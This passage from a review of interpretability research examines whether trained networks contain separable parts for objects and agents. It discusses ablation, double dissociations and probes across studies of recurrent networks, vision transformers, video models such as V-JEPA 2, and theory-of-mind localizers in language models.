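Saha and colleagues tested small recurrent networks, in which the activations at one moment feed into those at the next. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 short tasks based on neuroscience experiments. The main comparison was between two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

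Saha and colleagues built two versions of the network that differed in the function each unit applies to its total input. Softplus turns strongly negative inputs into almost zero, so a unit can be nearly silent in one task and active in another. Tanh gives values between −1 and 1, and units are rarely silent. Earlier work had found groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks, and Saha and colleagues reproduced this. They called a unit specialised if its activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. 74 per cent of softplus units were specialised, against 30 per cent of tanh units.

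| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by how much they varied | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, disabling the most specialised units did so much unintended damage that the index was zero. Training a permutation to find a better set of units raised the index only to 0.08, but rotating the space raised it to 0.37. The network therefore had separable parts that were not individual units, and testing only units would have missed them.

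The softplus score is slightly lower at the invertible level than at the orthogonal level, although the best invertible transformation cannot be worse than the best rotation. Training evidently did not always find the best Q, so a low score at any level may mean that the search failed.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy motion and colour signals together, with a cue for which one to judge. Invertible transformations, the most flexible level, separated motion from colour, but units and rotations did not. The table shows average accuracy, with chance at 0.50.

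| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion part disabled | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour part disabled | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder disabled | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Disabling the motion part almost eliminated the network's ability to judge motion but barely affected its ability to judge colour, and disabling the colour part had the reverse effect. Disabling the rest of the network lowered both scores by about 0.15, so the two judgments also depended on something they shared. A double dissociation between two parts therefore doesn't rule out a third part that both judgments use.

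The same networks show why a probe cannot replace ablation. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its signal, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Whether the transformation could create the separation

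Saha and colleagues trained an invertible matrix to find parts of the network that suit each task. For 256 units, this matrix contains 65,536 numbers, and training that many might produce a double dissociation in any network.

One reason to doubt this is that the transformation adds nothing to the network. If researchers apply Q and then reverse it without setting anything to zero, they recover the original activations exactly. They choose only which directions to delete, and the network has to perform the task with what is left. That choice could still exploit accidents, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls.

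In the ten motion and colour networks, they compared each trained transformation with 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. The trained transformations had an average DDI of 0.261, and the random ones 0.0009. They also trained new transformations after shuffling the correct answers, which gave a DDI of 0.010. No random or shuffled version matched the trained one for its network, so the transformations' flexibility alone does not produce the effect.

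A more informative control used pairs of tasks that share a computation. In both pairs, one task was to compare two stimuli. The other task was to make the same comparison after a delay in the first pair, and to make it while ignoring a second set of stimuli in the second pair. Even with the most favourable settings, the DDI for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in either kind of network.

This control also addresses the objection that a separation could come from the tasks' input signals rather than their computations. The networks receive a separate signal for each of the 11 tasks, so deleting the direction that carries one signal might ruin only that task. But tasks that share a computation also have different signals, and they did not separate.

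The published scores are still on the high side. The 0.47 for the tanh network is the best result from all the sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried, and during training they kept whichever version scored highest on a rough measure of separation. They selected the results for the shared tasks in the same way, so selection cannot explain the contrast between 0.47 and nearly zero, but it may have inflated the 0.47.

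Motion and colour also reach the network through different inputs, so part of that separation may come from the inputs rather than from what the network does with them. Films of balls and people would raise the same problem, because a transformation trained on them could separate round things from things with limbs instead of objects from agents. Using the same shapes in the object task and the agent task would remove most of this difference.

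### Results that rest on retrieval

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to large vision and language models, but tested the parts differently. In vision models, they looked for a split between content (what a picture shows) and style (its colours, texture and artistic treatment). The pictures showed 100 scenes, each in 100 styles. For each picture, they found the nearest neighbours using only the content part or only the style part of z, and counted how many shared that picture's content or style.

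An invertible transformation was used to split the representations of Swin-Base, a vision model, into a style part and a content part. Neighbours in the style part shared a picture's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content part, and neighbours in the content part shared its content 5.3 times as often as neighbours in the style part. When the transformation could only reorder units, both ratios were close to 1, so individual units did not separate style from content. Most of the other vision models showed a similar pattern, but the ResNet family did not. Language models gave comparable results for grammar and meaning.

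The paper's abstract describes these pairs as dissociating under ablation, but the experiments on the vision and language models measured retrieval, and no model lost an ability. The results show that content and style are stored in separable form, which is closer to decodability than to necessity. Saha and colleagues propose the missing test, which is to remove the content part and check whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge texture.

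They also tested the method on a pair they expected it not to separate. Using handwritten digits in many styles, they tried to separate a picture's content from its category, meaning which digit it was. A score of zero means that the supposed category part was no better than the content part at finding pictures of the same category. Category scored −0.08, while style scored 0.57 on the equivalent measure. The failure is reassuring because a part that specifies exactly what a picture shows must also contain its category, so any apparent separation would be spurious.

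A dissociation test could fail to separate object and agent representations because its tasks overlap. A complete description of a moving body includes its path, and the path often reveals the goal. If researchers looked for one part of the network that identifies the body's exact movements and another that identifies its goal, the first part would contain much of the information in the second, however the network was organised. They would need tasks in which neither answer reveals the other, such as judging whether a shape has vanished behind a screen and judging whether its detour was necessary.

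## Where trained networks represent objects

A network could represent objects in at least three senses. It could have units that respond to a category, such as lamps, it could encode which parts of a picture belong to the same thing, or it could keep a record of a thing that has gone out of sight. These senses differ when two identical lamps stand on a table and a screen then hides one of them. A lamp detector responds the same way to both lamps, so its response does not distinguish them. A code for which parts belong together can separate the lamps while both are in view. But if the hidden lamp is gone when the screen comes down, the network also needs a record of that lamp to detect that it is missing.

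Infants keep track of a particular object while it is hidden, so a lamp detector is a poor match for the infant object system, even if it detects lamps accurately.

### Units that respond to a category

From about 2015, researchers reported that networks trained to classify photographs had learned "object detectors", single units that seemed to respond to one kind of thing. Gale, Martin and colleagues disputed this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They studied AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and compared several ways of measuring how selective a unit is.

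One popular measure, precision, uses only the 60 images that activate a unit most. If 50 of them show lamps, the unit's precision is 0.83, and an influential 2015 study counted any unit above 0.75 as a detector. But Gale and colleagues used 721,536 images, about 720 per category, so precision doesn't measure how the unit responds to the other lamps or to most of the images without lamps.

Gale and colleagues therefore preferred two simpler measures: how many lamps push the unit above a threshold, and how many other pictures do. To take invented rates, even if 90 per cent of lamps and only 10 per cent of other pictures passed, that would be about 650 lamps and 72,000 other pictures, so fewer than one in a hundred of the pictures that activate the unit would show a lamp. In AlexNet, even the most selective units missed many members of their category, responded to many non-members, or both.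 The same was true of units that other researchers had labelled as object detectors in two newer networks.

It was also unclear whether networks needed such units. Gale and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which highly selective units were not especially important to performance, but they found that study's measure of selectivity misleading too.

Researchers have also reported much more selective units in networks that model human short-term memory. Each unit responded more strongly to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. These units appeared when a network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. The proposed explanation is that a network holding several items at once must avoid blending them. Tracking several objects presents a similar problem, but classifying one photograph does not.

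### Which parts belong together

Psychologists call the grouping of features into objects binding. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for it in networks that nobody had designed to do it. Their main example was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. The network divides a picture into 1,369 patches, and the researchers trained a probe to decide whether any two patches came from the same object:

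score = xᵀWy + b

Here x and y are the activations for the two patches, W is a table of learned weights and b is a constant. The score multiplies activations from one patch by activations from the other, so it can depend on how well the two match. A weighted sum did significantly worse. It adds a separate contribution from each patch, so it cannot depend on the match between them.

The best probe correctly judged whether two patches came from the same object in 90.2 per cent of pairs. Most pairs come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent. Accuracy depended on how the network was trained. A network trained to match pictures with captions reached 82.9 per cent, while one trained to fill in missing pixels reached 76.3 per cent.

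Li and colleagues then made a picture containing two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe could tell the identical cars apart, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars together. The network seems to separate individual objects in its middle layers and then lose some of that separation as it shifts towards representing categories, so researchers who examined only the final layer would miss much of the separation.

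#### Where binding breaks down

An accuracy of 90 per cent could come largely from easy pairs, since two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, ran what amounts to a breakdown test on the binding code. In DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, the probe joined 74 per cent of same-object pairs when the patches were less than three patches apart. For large objects, this fell to 50 per cent when they were more than 22 apart. The decline followed a simple curve:

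P(joined) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between the patches, a is the size of the part that fades with distance, λ sets how quickly it fades, and c is the level at which the curve flattens. On one collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43.

The curve levels off partly because the probe responds to category as well as distance. It was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. This gap remained when the pairs were matched for distance or size, and a rule based only on the similarity of the patches' activations showed a gap less than half as large.

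These limits differ from the ones in infants. Infants treat an object as a connected body, whose far end belongs to it as much as its near end. The network's code looks more like a mixture of "nearby" and "same kind of thing". The comparison is loose, because Singal measured distance in a straight line rather than along the object, and because photographs don't show whether things move together. One similarity to infants is that the network grouped the parts of partly covered objects as well as those of uncovered ones, once Singal had matched the objects for size. But the covered objects were still partly in view, so this is not evidence that the network keeps a record of hidden ones.

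#### Whether the network uses the binding code

Li and colleagues also tried a damage test. They took the part of each patch's activity that carries the binding signal and shuffled it among the patches of the same picture. They then retrained simple readouts for two tasks, labelling the picture by category and marking out individual objects, and scored them by how well the network's regions overlapped with the correct ones.

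| | Intact | Shuffled | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling by category | 44.1% | 39.2% | 11% |
| Marking out individual objects | 35.1% | 28.2% | 20% |

We would expect the larger loss for individual objects if the shuffled signal carried binding information. But Li and colleagues report no random control, and shuffling gives each patch false information, so the loss may overstate how much the tasks depend on the signal. They also say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on these tasks.

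The object signal occupies a small subspace and is easiest to read in the later-middle layers of DINOv2, so its location is fairly clear. The results don't show whether other abilities depend on that subspace, because both tasks involve finding things in a scene. A better comparison would include a task without objects, such as judging the direction of the light. The same probe could also test whether the network distinguishes objects from substances, by comparing a pile of sand with the sand-coated object from the infant study.

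### A sudden change a third of the way through

Testing whether a network follows an object over time requires video. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (February 2026), Sonia Joseph and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of two kinds of video network, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, to distinguish the physically possible videos in IntPhys from the impossible ones.

In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in the early layers and jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one. The pattern was the same whether the impossible film showed an object vanishing, changing shape or breaking its path.

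To find out what else became readable at that depth, the researchers made films of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction became reliably readable only around the jump.

Among the comparison tasks, a probe for detecting whether a film's frames had been shuffled showed a similar jump, but probes for counting objects and for recognising the contents of photographs did not. Shuffling frames disturbs the order of everything in the scene, so the change at this depth may concern events over time in general. If it marked the start of an object system, we might have expected a jump in counting objects as well.

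#### Separate directions in the same layers

Motion direction and physical possibility become readable together, which could mean that one depends on the other. Joseph and colleagues found that the two sets of probes used subspaces nearly at right angles, with average angles of 69 to 75 degrees in most layers.

Two unrelated subspaces also tend to be nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space. If one has k of the d dimensions, it should capture about k/d of the other by chance. In layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the expected overlap was 13.3 per cent, and the measured overlap was 12.9 per cent.

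Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse direction when it separates possible from impossible films, but their result doesn't quite show this. A layer could use the ball's direction to compute whether its path is possible and then store the answer along new dimensions. The answer would then occupy a different subspace from the direction information it depended on. The probes also learned from different films, which could separate their weights further. A direct test would delete the direction subspace and measure whether the network could still separate possible from impossible films.

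Deleting this information would require deleting many dimensions of the network's activity. When the researchers tried to change the direction that a probe read from that activity, adjusting one or a few dimensions had little effect, but adjusting those found by 20 successive probes reduced the average error from 83 to 12 degrees. A damage test that removed only one dimension from this network could easily show no effect and wrongly suggest that the network does not use the information.

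### Cutting attention to nearby patches

Some attention heads in the layers around the jump attend mainly to patches that are nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues suppressed this local attention in those layers and ran the probes again. V-JEPA 2 divides a short clip into eight time slots of two frames each. In the temporal condition, they suppressed attention to everything up to three slots away. In the combined condition, they suppressed attention to patches up to one slot away in time and up to three patches away in space.

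The table gives R² for motion direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The other columns give accuracy on IntPhys, where random guessing scores 50 per cent, and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| | Direction (R²) | IntPhys | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Temporal suppression | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
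| Combined suppression | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Combined suppression almost eliminated the direction score and more than halved the above-chance score on IntPhys, but lowered the ImageNet score by only 0.6 points. This is only a single dissociation, because no other kind of damage in the study lowered the ImageNet score and spared the video tasks. The ImageNet score may simply be harder to disrupt because nothing moves in a photograph, although the strongest suppression did reduce it to 11.2 per cent.

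The temporal condition is also much less local than its name suggests. With eight slots, cutting attention between slots up to three positions apart removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings, including every slot's pairing with itself.

#### Direction and IntPhys

The last two rows of the table appear to form a crossover. Direction scores higher under temporal suppression than under combined suppression (0.83 against 0.14), while IntPhys shows the reverse (51.9 against 61.7). If the numbers are reliable, they rule out a single shared resource.

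However, the two rows differ in strength as well as kind, since one cuts three time slots and the other only one. The full set of results allows a fairer comparison, with the same number of slots cut in both conditions:

| Slots cut | Temporal only: direction | Temporal only: IntPhys | Combined: direction | Combined: IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 76.4% | 0.14 | 61.7% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 60.6% | below 0 | 60.3% |
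| 3 | 0.83 | 51.9% | below 0 | 56.4% |

With one slot cut, the network does worse on both tasks under combined suppression, so there is no crossover. With two slots cut, the IntPhys scores are almost equal. With three, a crossover appears, but it depends on a 4.5-point difference in IntPhys accuracy, and the table has no error bars, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, removing more attention made the network better at IntPhys, which contradicts the assumption behind the usual inference from a crossover, that more damage never helps.

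A clearer pattern in these results is that the network apparently has two routes to a ball's direction and needs only one of them. Cutting attention up to three patches away left direction at 0.95, and cutting attention up to one slot away left it at 0.94, but cutting both brought it down to 0.14. Cutting only one route at a time would have wrongly suggested that neither matters.

This set of attention heads is a candidate for a dedicated object representation: its location is known, and the probes' scores depend on it. But the heads appear to process motion and the order of events, which the network would need to do for anything that moves, including a person or a stream of sand.

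### Testing for a hidden ball

A probe that separates possible from impossible films does not have to find a record of the hidden object, since many impossible films contain a visible jump. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested for the record itself. They used V-JEPA 2's predictor, which fills in the representation of missing patches, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They drew pairs of simple films in which a ball moves along a row. After a certain moment, the ball continues in one film and vanishes in the other.
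2. From that moment on, they withheld every patch along the ball's path, so the network received identical input for both films.
3. The predictor filled in the missing patches.
4. They compared its prediction with the encoder's representation of each complete film, and recorded which was closer.

They call this a belief probe, but it measures only which of two films a prediction more closely resembles. The score is the share of the 60 scenes in which the prediction is closer to the film with the ball.

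Half is not a safe baseline for this score, because a predictor that filled every gap with background would almost always fall on the vanished-ball side. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran the same test on scenes that never contained a ball. They also calculated the score of a predictor that just copied the last patches it received before the gap. The table shows the results for the middle of the three model sizes.

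| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| No ball, same gap | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Copy of last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| No ball, same gap | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Copy of last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The predictor lost the moving ball within 0.3 seconds, as did the smaller and larger models. It kept a stationary ball in some scenes, but after the first half-second it did worse than copying the last view would have.

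#### What the encoder still contains

When Xie and Alanwar gave the encoder the complete films, a simple probe predicted from its activations whether the ball was present with an accuracy of 1.00, even for the smallest balls. The encoder can therefore distinguish the two films, so it was not the problem. This result isn't evidence of memory, because the ball was in view.

A film in which a box closed over the ball and moved away is more informative, because the ball really was out of sight. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe could decode from the box's own patches whether the ball was inside, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it can combine the closed box with earlier frames that show the ball going in. It does not have to keep a record from moment to moment, as an infant does.

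The predictor made little use of this information. When the box opened after half a second, the predictor's prediction was closer to the film with the ball in only 5 per cent of scenes. The encoder's probe detected the ball in 2 per cent of the same predictions.

The predictor's output retains a trace of a hidden ball, but the trace is too weak to bring the prediction closer to the film with the ball than to the film without it. A probe trained directly on that output could distinguish almost perfectly between scenes in which a ball had become hidden and scenes without one. On a scale where 0 is the film without the ball and 1 is the film with it, the prediction for a moving ball was 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball.

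#### Why the predictor loses the ball

The predictor seems to fill a gap mainly from what surrounds it at the same instant. When the last four frames showed the ball again, the ball was visible at both ends of the gap, but the prediction changed only in the time slot next to those frames.

V-JEPA 2's training hid about 90 per cent of each picture, but this test left most of it visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90 per cent of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. At least one model can therefore use earlier information about the ball when there is less of the current picture to copy.

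The failure also occurs in models other than V-JEPA 2. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, retained only the largest ball, and only for about 0.3 seconds. Cosmos, which generates video one piece at a time, retained a ball in a stationary box but not in a moving one.

### What 3,000 training steps changed

Xie and Alanwar next trained the predictor alone, for 3,000 steps, on simple films in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Before this training, the middle-sized model predicted the ball in at most 17 per cent of scenes. Afterwards it predicted the ball in every scene, even when the box had been closed for 2.9 seconds, and it almost never predicted a ball in a box that had not contained one.

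The same program drew the training and test films, so a perfect score is less impressive. With backgrounds from real video, the score was 85 to 97 per cent. In films without a box, the trained predictor often still predicted a hidden ball, even when the final frames showed that the ball had gone. Xie and Alanwar therefore describe the result as an assumption learned in training, and they did not measure whether it harms the model's performance elsewhere.

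The training also raised the model's IntPhys score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. To test whether the model improved because it now kept track of hidden objects, Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on three other sets of films, without the practice at predicting what was inside an opened box. Objects moved normally in one set and stayed still in another. In the third, they jumped to a random position in every frame, so there was no continuing object to follow.

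| Training films | IntPhys score | Moving ball kept after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 88% |
| Objects stay still | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% |

The last two columns don't rise and fall together, though they should if IntPhys measured how well a model keeps a hidden object. The models trained on films of moving objects and of still objects had almost the same IntPhys score, but one kept the moving ball nearly five times as often as the other. The model trained on jumping objects kept it three times as often as the model trained on still ones, yet scored five points lower on IntPhys. None of the three reliably kept a ball in a closed box, so the improvement on IntPhys did not require that ability either.

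The ranking also depended on how the researchers calculated surprise. With another common scoring rule, the models trained on still and jumping objects scored almost the same. The researchers' version of that rule did not reproduce published scores, so it is useful only for comparing their own models. But the sensitivity to the scoring rule is another reason not to treat a difference of a few points on IntPhys as a measure of what a model retains.

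The jumping objects also make the belief probe's results harder to interpret. All three trained models kept a hidden stationary ball in at least 88 per cent of scenes, including the one whose training films contained no persisting objects apart from the background. That model may have learned the films' visual style, or learned to copy what was there before. On these films, the probe cannot distinguish either possibility from a representation of a lasting object.

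In a further experiment with real hands, the encoder mostly stopped representing a coin once a hand closed over it, so Xie and Alanwar trained the encoder too. The resulting models could tell a hand that still held a coin from one whose coin had been removed before it closed, although the test had only a few events. Their IntPhys scores fell to 27 and 31 per cent, well below chance, even though they had become better at representing the hidden coin.

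Xie and Alanwar locate the main failure with the ball and the box in the predictor, but they did not disable any of its parts, so their results don't show which units hold the trace or what else those units do. The released model keeps track of a moving ball too rarely for a damage test, but a trained predictor would be suitable. Researchers could disable the units that matter most for a ball in a closed box, then test the network on a hidden ball without a box, a hidden portion of sand, and a ball that rolls in full view. If the network lost track of both hidden balls but could still predict the sand and the visible ball, that would be much better evidence of a part that represents objects than any score on IntPhys.

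## Where trained networks represent agents

A network could tell living from non-living things without representing anyone's goals. It might classify a cat as animate but be unable to predict which toy the cat will chase. A network could also represent goals without telling living from non-living things, since a triangle that chases a square has a goal but is not alive. Tracking beliefs is a further ability, because a belief can differ from the facts. Researchers have looked for animacy, goals and beliefs in networks, and finding one is weak evidence for the others.

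The infant agent system mainly represents goals, which infants can infer from the movement of plain shapes. Most localization work, however, is on language models that answer questions about what story characters believe. The text already identifies the characters, so belief tracking is further from the infant agent system than a response to goal-directed motion would be.

### Animacy in sentences and pictures

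After "The bridge was inspected by the", a language model should predict a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word like "storm". Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used thousands of similar sentence pairs to look for an animacy circuit, a set of components and connections that produces this difference. They measured how much more likely each model rated several hundred words for people than several hundred words for inanimate things.

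To test a possible circuit, they ran a model on the "flooded" sentence but gave selected connections their activity from the "inspected" sentence. They then calculated how far the model's preference moved:

faithfulness = (patched − flooded) / (inspected − flooded)

Each term is the model's preference for people over things. A faithfulness of 1 means the selected connections account for the whole difference between the two sentences. Qwen 3 4B reached 0.85 with 1.74 per cent of its connections, while three other models needed 7 to 13 per cent. Random sets of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower.

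The circuits were spread through the models, with their most important components ranging from the first layer to the later ones. These components were mostly MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each piece of the input separately. The circuits transferred only partly to other animacy tasks.

All the animate words in this experiment refer to people, so a model could succeed by learning that engineers and other people inspect things, without representing what makes something an agent. The comparison with random connections also doesn't show whether grammar or arithmetic needs the same circuit.

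In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) found that networks trained on unlabelled photographs separated animate from inanimate things. Each network contained 4, 8 or 16 smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sent each photograph to two of them. The router tended to send photographs of animals to some experts and photographs of vehicles to others, and the same division appeared in independently trained networks.

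The pictures an expert received were a poor guide to what it responded to. One expert seemed to prefer deer, but tests on a much wider range of pictures showed that it preferred grainy textures. In a four-expert network, the router sent one expert mainly animal-related pictures, but fine-grained patterns best predicted how strongly that expert responded. Different experts also separated categories about equally well. These results describe what the experts respond to, so they don't show whether the network needs a particular expert to recognise animals.

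### Goals and motion

Studies that locate goals in vision or video networks are hard to find, although some may exist. A related study of motion, *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026), compares video networks with the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. The researchers trained decoders to read the direction of motion from responses to natural videos, then tested them on versions without the objects' appearance. The decoders still worked on the macaques' brain activity but failed on the networks'.

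A network might recognise one person chasing another but miss the same chase between two triangles if its representation of motion depends on appearance. The experiment is indirect evidence for this, because it tested direction rather than goals, and a triangle still has a visible shape. It found a failure to transfer from natural videos to motion alone. Video networks can represent the motion of plain shapes, since Joseph and colleagues could read a rolling ball's direction from V-JEPA 2.

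### A belief localizer that did not work

The usual localizer for beliefs comes from brain imaging. It compares stories about a person with a false belief to stories about something like an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an old version of a scene separate from the current one, but only the false-belief stories require theory of mind, which is reasoning about beliefs and other mental states.

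*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* tested this method in August 2025 on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The researchers selected belief units using ten stories of each kind, and mathematics units by contrasting 100 sums of numbers from 100 to 200 with 100 sums of numbers from 1 to 20.

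For each localizer, they set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and tested the model on three benchmarks from the same domain. They compared the drop in performance with the drop from disabling a random 1 per cent, repeated 15 times, or the 1 per cent with the lowest localizer scores. Disabling the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than both alternatives on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, disabling the lowest-scoring units caused a significantly larger drop than disabling the top ones.

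The researchers also disabled mathematics units, which lowered accuracy on all three belief benchmarks more than disabling belief units did. If the localizers had found one part dedicated to beliefs and another dedicated to mathematics, disabling the belief units should have lowered accuracy more.

The comparison with the lowest-scoring units is less informative than it seems. The researchers describe these units as the least involved in the task, but they ranked units from the most positive difference to the most negative, so the lowest-scoring mathematics units responded more to easy sums than to hard ones. A model could well need these units for mathematics.

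This does not explain why disabling the selected units did no more harm than disabling random ones. Part of the reason may be that there were only ten stories of each kind. With so few, the top 1 per cent of units would have t-values above about 2.5 even if no unit really distinguished beliefs from photographs. The failure is good evidence against this localizer, but it does not show that the models have no specialised units for beliefs.

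### Theory of mind and irony

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a much larger set of stimuli to ask whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning depend on the same units. Pragmatic reasoning means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, such as recognising that someone stuck in traffic who says "Great, we'll be early" is being ironic. The February 2026 study had 100 examples of each kind of story, written by GPT-5 from examples based on brain-imaging experiments. Its localizers came from four sets of contrasts:

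- **Latent beliefs:** false beliefs and unmet desires, against outdated pictures, descriptions and hidden mechanical causes.
- **Communicative intent:** deceptive and ironic remarks, against literal and meaningless ones.
- **Game beliefs:** why a player in a money game made a choice, against what the player ended up with.
- **Moral intent:** knowingly harming someone else, against accidentally harming oneself.

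Each of the four sets supplied a simple localizer, which pooled all the set's target stories and all its control stories. A fifth simple localizer combined the four sets. Three stricter localizers, called conjunctive, brought the total to eight. They scored each unit by its weakest contrast between any kind of target story and any kind of control story.

The researchers tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma families. They disabled at most 1 per cent of the units by setting them to zero, and compared the result with disabling the same number of units whose t-values were closest to zero. These least selective units are a better control than the lowest-scoring units used in the August 2025 test.

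They made six predictions. Disabling the selected units should lower scores on both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning, in each case by more than disabling the control units does. It should not lower scores on two general language benchmarks, and the loss in pragmatic reasoning should be larger than any loss in general language.

Averaged over all models and localizers, the results supported every prediction except the last. The estimated loss was 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatic reasoning (regression coefficients, not percentage points; higher values mean more damage). But the difference from the control units was only 0.06 (95 per cent credible interval 0.02 to 0.11) for theory of mind and 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) for pragmatic reasoning. Disabling the control units, which barely distinguished the stories, therefore did about three quarters as much damage as disabling the localized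 units.

The localizers also gave very different results. In this table, the middle two columns show how much more damage lesioning the selected units did than lesioning the control units, and the last column shows the loss on the general language benchmarks.

| Localizer | Theory of mind, beyond control | Pragmatics, beyond control | General language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game beliefs | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.36 (0.06 to 0.64) |
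| Latent beliefs, simple | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.50) |
| Latent beliefs, conjunctive | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.28) | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.47) |
| All four sets, simple | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.40) |
| Latent beliefs and communicative intent, conjunctive | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
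| Communicative intent, simple | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.07) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |
| Communicative intent, conjunctive | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.13 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.03 (−0.27 to 0.33) |
| Moral intent | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) |

Only the first three localizers found units that did clearly more damage than the controls when disabled, and one of those results is borderline. The game localizer had the largest effect, but it also lowered general language performance, so its units are not specific to social reasoning. The simple version of the latent-beliefs localizer gives the best support for the researchers' view, though its effect on general language performance could range from no loss to a substantial one.

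Irony and deception are pragmatic phenomena, so we would expect the communicative-intent localizers to find units that pragmatic reasoning depends on. With the conjunctive version, disabling the control units damaged pragmatic reasoning more than disabling the selected units did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this localizer's failure puzzling. None of the eight localizers selected units whose loss reliably damaged pragmatic reasoning more than general language. The game-beliefs localizer came closest, with a difference of 0.22 (−0.09 to 0.55).

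### What a shared deficit shows

Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret their results as suggestive evidence for functional integration, meaning that a model reuses its representations of mental states across tasks. They used theory-of-mind stories to select units, and disabling those units also impaired pragmatic reasoning. Human brain studies have found a similar overlap. Across 48 models, theory-of-mind accuracy correlated with pragmatic reasoning accuracy (r = 0.68) and predicted it better than general language scores did.

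But anything both tasks need could cause a shared deficit. Many of the theory-of-mind and pragmatics questions require a model to read a short story, remember who did what, and choose an answer. A model that lost track of the story would do badly on both, even if its representations of minds were intact.

Scores fell on theory of mind and pragmatics, with no clear loss in general language. We would expect the same pattern if the model's memory for stories were damaged. The two language benchmarks don't rule this out. One tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, and the other tests whether it can tell how one sentence relates to another. A model that remembers passages poorly might still do well on both.

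A further experiment on 13 of the models makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers tested entity tracking with descriptions of boxes and their contents, which involve no people. For most of the localizers, disabling the theory-of-mind units affected this task more than theory of mind or pragmatic reasoning. It affected analogies less, including some between whole stories, so text length is probably not the main cause. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may share entity-tracking mechanisms as well as social reasoning.

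These units do not meet the definition of a dedicated representation, because the network also needs them for a non-social task. The social units that Han and colleagues disabled looked more selective, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The stories about photographs could provide a better test. Researchers could disable the belief units, then ask the model about false beliefs and outdated photographs in stories with the same number of events. If the model failed on both, it would probably have lost a general ability to keep two versions of a scene separate. If it failed only on beliefs, memory would be a much less likely explanation. Researchers could also select units with the boxes task and check whether disabling them damages the model's understanding of irony just as much.

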